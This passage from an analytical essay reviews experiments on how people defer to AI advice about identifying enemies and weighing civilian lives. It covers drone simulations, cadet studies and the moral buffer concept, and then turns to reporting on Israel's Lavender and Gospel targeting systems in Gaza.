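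Software does not give orders in the legal sense, so an officer who approves a bad recommendation cannot claim to have been following orders. But a commander might order staff to approve everyone the software scores at seven or above, without further checks. Unlike an order to shoot villagers on their way home, this order does not make it obvious who will die, and it may be illegal because of a threshold or a test that the staff have never seen. They might have to ask how often a score of seven is wrong before they had any reason to feel revulsion.

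## Experiments on following a machine's advice about who is an enemy

Staff might approve everyone with a score of seven because they trust the score more than their own reading of the evidence, rather than because a commander has made it policy. To measure this, researchers have asked people to identify a target, shown them a machine's assessment of it, and recorded whether they changed their minds. In some experiments people gave up their own answer most of the time, and in others they took hardly any notice of the machine.

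### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most striking deference, in two experiments. Participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Each photograph had a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had been. After the participant had answered and rated their confidence, a robot agreed or disagreed. The participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or leave.

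The robot could not actually analyse the photographs, and it disagreed with participants in half the trials whether or not they were right. It had told them that it could process such images but was fallible, and that the decisions were up to them. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were correct.

Holbrook and colleagues wanted participants to take the choice seriously, so they showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians, which meant participants could not protect the innocent simply by never firing.

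The first experiment had 135 undergraduates, about half of whom sat with a life-sized humanoid robot while the rest saw a projection of it. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. In the second experiment, 423 American adults took part online and reversed theirs in 67.3% of cases. Almost nobody changed their answer when the robot agreed. The choice to fire or leave followed the same pattern, going against the participant's first identification after a disagreement in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

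The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the online group it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. Random advice can lower accuracy because most first answers were right, so most of the answers the robot contradicted were right too. The drop was limited to trials where the robot disagreed. Over all trials, the students' accuracy would have fallen to about 63% and the online group's to about 53%.

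The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid and in 65.1% of those with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. This matters for decision support because military software looks much more like the text box.

The participants' deference was not clearly unreasonable. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure than those who didn't (49% against 66% among the students). The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their deference was automation bias, but they could not find out how inaccurate the robot was. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, its mistakes had been unrelated to the students' own, and the students had deferred just as often, their accuracy would have risen from 72%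 to about 82%. The experiments show that uncertain people readily defer to a machine whose quality they don't know, and that this is harmful when the machine is bad.

The experiments also don't show that people defer to machines more than to other people, because no participant received advice from a human. Participants who struggled to remember a symbol might have deferred just as often to a stranger.

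In both experiments, participants changed their minds less often when they had first identified a target as a civilian than when they had first identified it as an enemy. The difference was larger for the decision to fire than for the identification. Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to simulate killing, and suggest that people may be less open to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back. If participants first identified about as many enemies as civilians, the robot's random objections prevented more strikes than they caused.

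This restraint is notable because the instructions gave participants no reason for it, as they were told that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. But the restraint was only partial, since many participants who had correctly identified civilians still changed their answer and fired because a robot disagreed.

### Nine thousand people and a silhouette

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military AI, compared machine advice with human advice in an experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

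Respondents had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

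Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so when the aircraft was harder to see, and just under two points more likely when the survey described the adviser as well tested. They followed the AI more than the human when the adviser was still being tested, but followed the human more when the adviser was well tested, so they had no general preference for machines.

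Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how people's existing knowledge of AI affected their response to its advice. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to judge it better. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. This fits the prediction, but a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right. The estimate for people with the most background is also based on few people, as only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

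Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task have little reason to stick to their own answers, so a survey of this kind provides only limited evidence about trained analysts.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, most of whom will become army officers, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

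The main comparison included only advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where respondents could check it against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%.

Both percentages understate how often people made this error when the advice was wrong, because they include trials in which the advice was right and the error was impossible. The cadets made 20 such errors in 516 trials. The advice was wrong in about half of those trials, so their error rate when given wrong advice was 20 out of roughly 258, or nearly 8%. For the civilians it was 143 out of roughly 796, or 18%. Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model that includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. It gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. By either method, the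 cadets' error rate was less than half the civilians'.

Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion is doubtful because, if the AI gave cadets correct advice in about 258 trials, the 229 counted as rejections are almost nine in ten of them. A cadet could reject correct advice only after first giving a wrong answer, and cadets who got 77% of the practice rounds right are very unlikely to have been wrong that often in the easier test rounds. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet and the AI were probably both right, so the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

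The paper acknowledges that its measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made too little use of AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. If officers behave the same way, training them to trust software more would not address the main cause.

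The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and on decisions with serious consequences may have made the cadets more discerning, but say they can't prove it. The cadets' responses to the adviser's description give this explanation some support. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still being tested, and about equally often for an AI and a human. The matched civilians showed no significant difference in either comparison. The cadets also doubted more than the civilians did that AI is generally more accurate than people.

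The advice was random in both cases, so the description of the adviser's testing gave the cadets no information about how accurate the advice was. Judging an adviser by its testing is sensible if the description is honest.

The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They scored 77% in practice, while the civilians scored 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses no accuracy, on average, by following random advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and shows no link between them and following wrong advice, but a score from five rounds is only a rough measure of skill.

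The difference between the civilians and the cadets may also partly reflect when they were tested. The civilians answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025, when most students had probably seen one give a confident but false answer. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft was no easier in 2025 than in 2022. That is true, but the experiment measures how people respond to an AI's advice, and their view of AI may well have changed. Giving the task to young civilians today would help to separate the effect of training from the effect of the date. The groups could still differ in other ways, because West Point selects its students and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

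In both groups, the task ended with classifying aircraft as "friendly" or "enemy". Nobody had to decide whether to kill, and none of the aircraft was civilian. The cadets' results therefore concern only factual assessment, and can't show whether people training to be officers share the reluctance that Holbrook and colleagues saw.

### A rifle or a camera

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy were asked whether to shoot. It tested vision AI, software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen. The participants acted as gunners controlling a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons,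 and the order was to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Each clip lasted about 20 seconds and showed a person who came into view and eventually produced an object. In one series the object was a rifle or an unusually shaped camera, and the person wore either military or civilian clothes. In the other the object was a gun or a phone, and the person was a man or a woman. The researchers added labels like those of a commercial system to some clips, some correct and some wrong, and left the others unlabelled. Each participant saw 12 of the 24 clips. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot a person with a weapon and to hold fire on a person with a camera or phone.

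The first round had 54 participants, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed a label, so they darkened and blurred it and tested 27 more trainees. The labels still had no significant effect. With clear footage, participants decided correctly 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with a wrong one. With blurred footage, the figures were 69.4%, 66.7% and 72.2%. The higher score with wrong labels on blurred footage is probably due to chance.

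Labels may still have an effect despite these results. In the clear rifle-and-camera clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.21. This is compatible with a correct label raising the odds of a right decision by half, or cutting them by a third, compared with the average across the three labelling conditions. The blurred clips are even less informative because each series had only 162 decisions. The largest estimate for these clips suggested that participants did worse when the rifle-and-camera clips had no label, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. An earlier pilot study by the same group also suggested that labels have some influence.

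The object in the person's hands mattered far more. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothes with a wrong label was 93.7% if the object was a rifle and 32.1% if it was a camera. About two-thirds of participants would therefore have shot someone holding a camera, rising to about four-fifths in the blurred clips. The paper attributes this to the camera's odd shape.

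The paper also describes the participants as hesitant to pull the trigger, because 96.1% of decisions were correct for withholding fire and only 68.9% for shooting. These figures fit the camera results only if they are grouped by what participants chose to do. In that case, nearly all their decisions to hold fire were right, but almost a third of their shots hit someone with a camera or a phone, which is a sign that they shot too readily, at least in the camera clips.

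A correct "camera" label could therefore have made participants more restrained. It did not clearly do so, although the analysis estimated the effect of labels across all the clips in a series, not for the camera clips alone. Participants remained confident even when they were wrong. Many reported that they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake, so later correct labels may have come too late to help.

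### Why some people deferred and others did not

Part of the contrast comes from different ways of measuring reliance. One common measure, used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Holbrook's figures of 58.3% and 67.3% are of this kind. The 23% in the nine-country survey also includes rounds in which the adviser agreed, so respondents had nothing to change. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so the survey's respondents may have followed the adviser in up to 46% of disagreements, which is much closer to Holbrook's results.

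After the same adjustment, the cadets still differ greatly from everyone else. If they were as accurate in the test as in practice, the AI's wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 200 times, and they followed it in 20 of those cases, or 10%. For the matched civilians, the rate would be about 35%, or somewhat less if they did better in the test than in practice.

The difference probably has more to do with how much people could check, since they deferred most where they had the least evidence. In Holbrook's task the symbol had vanished, and looking at the photograph for longer could not bring it back. In the easier aircraft rounds, respondents could compare the wings and tail with a guide. The Australian gunners watched the person for 20 seconds and could see the object for themselves. Similarly, within Holbrook's experiments, the participants who deferred were less certain than those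 who did not.

Checking the label on a picture of a truck resembles the Australian task, while judging a prediction that a man belongs to an armed group is closer to Holbrook's. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, people will defer more to such predictions than to image labels, even though the predictions are harder to check and more dangerous for the man concerned.

The three groups also had different opportunities to learn how accurate the machine was. The Australian participants could catch it mislabelling a rifle, and said that this destroyed their trust. Holbrook's participants never learned whether the robot was right, so its poor record could not reduce their trust. Targeting staff may often be closer to Holbrook's participants, because they may never learn who died in a strike.

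Training may matter too, but no single experiment isolates it. Holbrook and colleagues tested no soldiers, the Australian team tested no civilians, and the West Point comparison can't separate the effect of training from those of skill, selection and the passage of three years. A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), suggests that serving personnel don't defer automatically. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the software's output reduced the aversion. Their reluctance was an error only if the recommendations were good, and a survey experiment can't reproduce months of working with a system that is usually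 right.

None of the three lines of work meets that last condition. The robot and the aircraft adviser were right about half the time, and the Australian labels included many deliberate mistakes. A system in military use should be much more accurate, and that accuracy can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct identifications in a row may examine the next one less closely than a cadet examined a stranger's advice about an aircraft.

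The experiments were also short, and their participants were not in danger or exhausted. Fatigue may affect more than the willingness to follow advice. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Fatigue did not change their use of the automatic aid, but the aid did not improve their performance even when they were alert.

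None of the three experiments tested what happens when the software raises no alert, a gap that Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in their own design. In all three, the participant received advice about a target already in front of them, so the experiments could measure only the error of accepting a bad recommendation. A person can also fail to act because there was no alert, for instance by missing a family in a building that the software has marked as empty. This second error may be more serious for civilians, because an officer who doesn't know the family is there has no reason to feel reluctant about the strike.

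## Experiments on machine advice, civilian lives and felt responsibility

Even an officer who knows exactly who is in a house must still judge whether killing one of them justifies the deaths of the others. A few researchers have tested whether a machine's advice can sway such decisions. Some have also asked people how responsible they felt, since someone who feels less responsible for a strike may take less care over it.

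### Drone operators with an aggressive or a conservative AI

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets played drone operators on a simulated battlefield. They decided whether to attack based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Only one of the three types of trial was morally hard. The cadets completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

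The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the hard trials, but this alone doesn't show that cautious input was as persuasive as aggressive input. The cadets said they felt less responsible when working with either AI. However, an indirect measure suggested that their sense of agency was stronger in the hard trials.

These last two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Stated responsibility fell when an AI was present, while the indirect measure rose when the choice was hard. A cadet could feel strongly that a difficult decision was their own and still say that the AI was partly responsible for it.

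### Measuring agency with a tone

The indirect measure uses people's perception of time. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when their own voluntary action caused the tone, an effect called intentional binding. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. If the real delay is 500 milliseconds, a cadet who estimates 350 shows more binding than one who estimates 380.

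This method is useful because participants don't have to describe themselves. Cadets asked how responsible they feel may say what they think a good officer should say, but they are unlikely to know which estimate of a delay would make them look good. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a study of officer cadets, used the same method while the cadets decided whether to obey orders to give someone an electric shock.

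Psychologists disagree about what the effect measures. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes an early experiment in which magnetic brain stimulation made participants move involuntarily. The delay then seemed longer instead of shorter, which suggested that the effect depends on intention. But *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites later studies that found a comparable effect without any intended action. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research suggesting that the effect depends on seeing one event as the cause of another, and that attention and predictability may also contribute.

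If these critics are right, the cadets' shorter estimates of the delay in the hard trials may not reflect a stronger sense of agency over their decisions. Hard trials demand more attention than easy ones, and that alone might change how long a delay seems.

### What the pilot and the follow-up found

The same group had developed its task in a pilot with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, which Salatino, Prével and colleagues described in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023). The cadets saw a grid representing a radar display, with groups of allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of the trials, an enemy. The lives at risk were those of their own side, not of civilians. If the cadets spared the enemy, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy, but in the hard trials it might also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability of 10% to 50% depending on how close they were.

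Suppose that 20 allies are close enough to have a 30% chance of dying in an attack. The attack would kill six of them on average, while holding fire would lead to five allied deaths, so a cadet who wants to lose as few allies as possible should hold fire. With ten allies at the same distance, an attack would kill three on average, and the cadet should attack.

In every block, the cadets could display an outline of the danger area. In one block they also saw a coloured scale showing the risk to allies, and in another they got a yes-or-no recommendation for the option with the lower expected losses. They attacked in 54% of the hard trials, and this rate did not differ significantly between the types of support.

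This result is weak evidence that the cadets ignored the recommendations. Of the 15 combinations of numbers and probabilities, seven favoured attacking, seven favoured holding fire and one was a tie. A cadet who followed every recommendation would have attacked about half the time, which is close to what the cadets did overall. The attack rate could therefore stay the same even if the advice changed many individual decisions.

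Across all trials, the cadets chose the less harmful option 94.1% of the time with the basic display, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the scale and the recommendation was statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the recommendation improved on the basic display.

Stated responsibility changed much more. On a scale from −100 (not responsible at all) to 100 (entirely responsible), the cadets' average rating was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The risk scale did not recommend anything. It only summarised a risk that the cadets could have worked out themselves, yet they felt less responsible when they used it. If this holds for real targeting, software that only estimates civilian deaths may also make officers feel less responsible.

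Salatino and colleagues expected the indirect measure of agency to fall as well, as it had in a 2012 flight-simulator experiment when automation did more of the work. It did not change significantly with the level of support, but it differed between easy and hard trials. The cadets judged the delay to be nearly 30 milliseconds longer in the hard trials, a sign of weaker agency. The later experiment found a difference in the opposite direction.

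The pilot study's explanation is that people may distance themselves from an action that could turn out badly. The study also reports a flaw in the program, which may not have divided the short and long delays equally among the types of trial. If the hard trials happened to include more long delays, the cadets would have given longer estimates in those trials regardless of what they felt. Such imbalances should mostly cancel out over many cadets if the program drew a new random order for each one. The two results are opposite and the measure is disputed, so it is too early to say how hard choices affect implicit agency.

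The evidence on how responsible people say they feel is more consistent. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers on scenarios that put civilians, infrastructure and allied troops at risk. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation, and then saw a picture of the outcome. Their average responsibility rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was also slightly lower when they had 4 seconds (71) than when they had 15 (73).

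Participants attacked in 60% of the hard trials, and the only effect on attacks the paper reports is from the type of trial. Salatino and colleagues nevertheless take the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that hurried people rely too much on machines. But people may feel less responsible for a rushed decision because they had no time to think, and the comparison includes decisions they made without any AI, so the ratings can't show that people relied too much on it.

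Even the lowest of these averages, 59, is well above the midpoint of zero, so none comes close to a denial of responsibility. A lower rating may also be partly accurate. If software selected the facts and recommended an action, its makers contributed to the decision, although the law still holds the officer responsible.

### When only one option is left

How responsible people feel may depend more on how much choice advice leaves them than on whether they receive it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 members of the public supervised an autonomous delivery drone through ten critical situations. There were six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or blocked those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action. In the last situation the drone crashed whatever they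 chose, and they then rated their responsibility.

Participants felt less responsible when the AI left them a single action, but those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. They also made better, safer decisions only when left with a single action.

An officer who receives one nominated target is in a similar position to the group with one action, since the officer can only approve or reject it. Rejecting every action did nothing to save the drone, and participants with one action rejected it in only 22 of 700 decisions. But rejecting a strike can save lives, so it is a real choice as long as the officer has the time and information to make it. If these results carry over to targeting, a choice between two ways of carrying out an attack, or between attacking now and waiting, might be enough to keep an officer feeling responsible. Faas and colleagues warn designers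 against offering pseudo-choices for this purpose, such as an option that nobody could sensibly take.

### Three months with a robot adviser

The Belgian cadets used their AI only during an experiment, but officers may work with the same system for months. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who worked with an adviser for three months as part of a course. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped the cadets gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats in a simulated command centre.

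At the end, each cadet faced a war dilemma with five options. At one extreme, all the soldiers would die (about 6 million people) and all the civilians would live. At the other, all the civilians would die (about 4 million) and all the soldiers would live. The other three options divided the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

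After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same among cadets advised by the robot (20 of 41) and those advised by the person (10 of 21). However, the groups were so small that this result is consistent with the robot being about 25 percentage points more or less persuasive than the person. After the second recommendation, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again.

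The cadets' written explanations show that they did not trust the robot in the same way as a person. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody questioned whether the human adviser was capable of moral reasoning, though one cadet called him an idiot and another could not remember who he was. Distrust of the robot did not make its advice less effective overall, and a cadet who doubted its morals could still accept the argument that fewer deaths are better.

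Some cadets would follow this argument only so far. One chose the option with the second-lowest death toll because choosing the lowest, which meant killing only civilians, "would make me a monster". Defenders of human judgement value this kind of revulsion, but it rarely appears in these experiments. It led the cadet to reject the most extreme option but still sacrifice some civilians.

### Persuasion or a wish to please

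Tossell and colleagues call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values after briefly giving way to an adviser. The results partly fit this description, since 16 of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation ended with their original answer. Most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so the second recommendation gave them a reason to return to that position.

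But the same pattern would appear if cadets did what the latest message asked. The adviser gave them no new facts between the second and third choices, only a different goal. One cadet described changing an answer "to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death" (SIEMA was the adviser's name), and seems to have taken the recommendation as an instruction. Explanations this deferential never made up more than 8% of responses, but people don't always know or admit that they are trying to please someone. The cadets were also students taking part in the study within their course, and the adviser had just asked them to reconsider.

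The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so it can't show how many cadets changed their minds just because they were asked again. Every cadet also received the recommendations in the same order. If half had received the advice to protect civilians first, the researchers could have seen whether cadets return to their own values or follow the most recent advice. The experiment shows that many cadets will revise a moral judgement when asked again, but not how much of the revision is due to the adviser.

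The final answers suggest that the two recommendations did not influence the cadets equally. About a third of the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at first, and only one ended up less so. Six of the 32 cadets who had not changed their answers after the first recommendation changed them after the second, all towards protecting civilians. Advice to spare civilians may be more persuasive, or people may be more influenced by the last advice they receive.

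The dilemma is also very different from real targeting decisions. No officer approving a strike chooses between millions of soldiers and millions of civilians, and the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians even if they would reduce the total number of deaths. Several cadets made this point when they refused the first recommendation. A recommendation to strike a house where four people are expected to die might be harder to resist, because the officer would not obviously be breaking a rule by following it.

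### The moral buffer

Such experiments might reveal the danger that the engineer Mary Cummings, whose idea of certifying weapons before battle Heller took up, calls a moral buffer. A moral buffer is distance, created by something such as a computer interface or an automated recommendation, that lets people separate themselves morally from what they do. Cummings's *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) dealt with weapons that need a person only when their goal changes. Her *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) extended the idea to decision support.

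Cummings distinguishes this buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for how people switch off their conscience to do something reprehensible. A buffer can make disengagement easier even if nobody intended it to. One of her examples is a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful dog. Another is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but Cummings feared that overworked staff would treat its output as the default, and that a doctor could then say the computer had decided to turn off life support.

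Cummings argues that an interface can create two kinds of distance, by hiding the victim and by making the computer seem to be the one deciding. For the first, she relies on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of sight and out of contact.

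A screen can also bring the victim closer, so Milgram's results don't show that every screen has this effect. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a 2026 review, cites preliminary evidence that drone operators who carry out strikes experience more moral distress and burnout than those who only watch. This agrees with the accounts of drone crews who grieved for people they had killed. Any buffer these operators had did not protect them well. An analyst who sees a score instead of a face has more of the distance that Cummings describes, but none of the experiments above compared seeing a score with seeing a face.

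The Belgian experiments are better evidence on whether a computer can seem to share the decision, and they give this part of the moral buffer idea reasonable support. Participants repeatedly said they felt less responsible when they had decision support, even when the display gave no recommendation. An experiment by Petersen and Almor, summarised in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026), also supports Cummings's attention to small details of design. People assigned responsibility for harm differently when a text described an AI as an agent ("Dr. AI advised") instead of as a tool, though people with experience of such systems were less affected.

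The military experiments offer little support for the more worrying part of the idea, that people who feel less responsible will do more harm. In the pilot, felt responsibility fell sharply while the attack rate did not change significantly. In the later experiment, felt responsibility fell with both the conservative AI and the aggressive one, so losing it does not by itself push people towards attacking. The AI's recommendation probably mattered more. None of these studies measured guilt, compassion or how carefully people decided, and a buffer might affect those before it affected the number of attacks.

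Some civilian experiments come closer to showing harm. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided money with a stranger and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave less, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Generous people involved it more often than selfish ones, so it is less likely that its users gave less because they were already less generous. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, who acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. But delegating a task is different from taking advice, which leaves the decision to a person, and keeping a little extra money is far less serious than killing someone.

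People may also actively seek a moral buffer. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes moral buffering as an often unconscious way of avoiding guilt, which gives people a motive to defer to a machine even when doing so makes the decision worse. If this motive were strong, people should rely on the software most when a strike is likely to kill civilians. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* relied on it less in such cases, perhaps because their decisions were hypothetical and they had no real guilt to avoid.

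### Whether cautious advice could strengthen restraint

If advice can influence moral decisions, armed forces could use it to encourage officers to hold fire. Two findings suggest that such advice might work better than advice to attack. In the robot experiment on deference in identifying enemies, participants were more easily persuaded to switch from firing to sparing someone than the reverse. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice on nine dilemmas about whether to sacrifice someone to benefit others. Advice that appealed to moral rules reliably led more people to follow the rule, while advice to produce the best total outcome had little effect. AI and human advisers were about equally influential.

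The American cadets only partly fit this pattern, because advice to minimise total deaths swayed nearly half of them. They had worked with their adviser for three months, which may have made them more receptive, but the study had no group of newcomers for comparison. Many people are already reluctant to kill civilians, which can make advice to hold fire easier to accept than advice to kill them.

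Cautious advice can also be wrong. In the Belgian pilot, holding fire meant losing five allied lives, and a system that always recommended it would have been wrong in nearly half of the hard trials. Officers would also soon stop paying attention to a system that warned them about every strike. Warnings would be more useful if the system gave them only when civilians were probably present or waiting would do little harm, and showed the officer the evidence.

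The cadets reported feeling less responsible even with the conservative AI, so an officer who holds fire on a machine's advice may be obeying it more than exercising judgement. This hardly matters to the people who survive, but it could matter later, when the software recommends a strike that the officer ought to refuse. Dobos and colleagues discuss the fear that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them, a loss the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. All the experiments here were too short to test this, including the three-month one, in which participants gave moral judgements only at the end.

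To keep officers using their own judgement, a system could present the competing considerations together instead of recommending a single answer, as Tossell and colleagues propose. An officer might see the expected civilian deaths beside the disadvantages of delay, and have to explain the choice. Cummings cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues that supports asking for an explanation. Participants in a flight simulation who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer automation bias errors, both in following bad advice and in missing problems the system had not reported. They also performed better overall.

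Nobody in these experiments gave that kind of help to people weighing civilian lives, so its effect on restraint is unknown. It would at least be harder to misuse than a recommendation, because anyone who can set an adviser to be conservative can also make it aggressive. Nearly all the cadets who accepted their adviser's first goal changed their answers again when it gave them the opposite goal.

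## Lavender and Gospel: machine-generated targets in Gaza

During the war in Gaza, the Israeli army's Lavender system rated how likely people were to be militants. According to a senior Israeli intelligence officer, the army lowered the score that made someone a target on days when targets ran short, so that the system would produce more. He was one of six officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

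All six officers are anonymous, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they said. A second source of testimony is *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. It draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Many of them also spoke anonymously, and one soldier explained that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

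### Buildings and people

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other objects as targets, while Lavender proposes people. Dwoskin describes Gospel as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms, which analysts use to search a shared store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media data. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a stock of locations ready for attack. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day.

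Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to Abraham's sources. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find similar people. Being in a WhatsApp group with a militant raised a person's score, as did frequently changing phones or addresses. The sources said that it sometimes flagged militants' relatives, police officers, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Some of these errors may have come from the training data. One source said the developers had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, so the data on militants included civilians.

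### The process the officers described

Before the war, according to Abraham, only senior commanders were "human targets" whom the army could bomb at home with civilians around them. There were only a few dozen such men, so officers could spend a long time establishing each one's rank, address and movements. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. It didn't know who most of the junior members were. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

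About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, officers only had to confirm that the target was a man, usually from his voice, because the military wings have no women. This check could not detect when Lavender had marked the wrong man. One source said that the system marked some minors because it did not require targets to be over 17.

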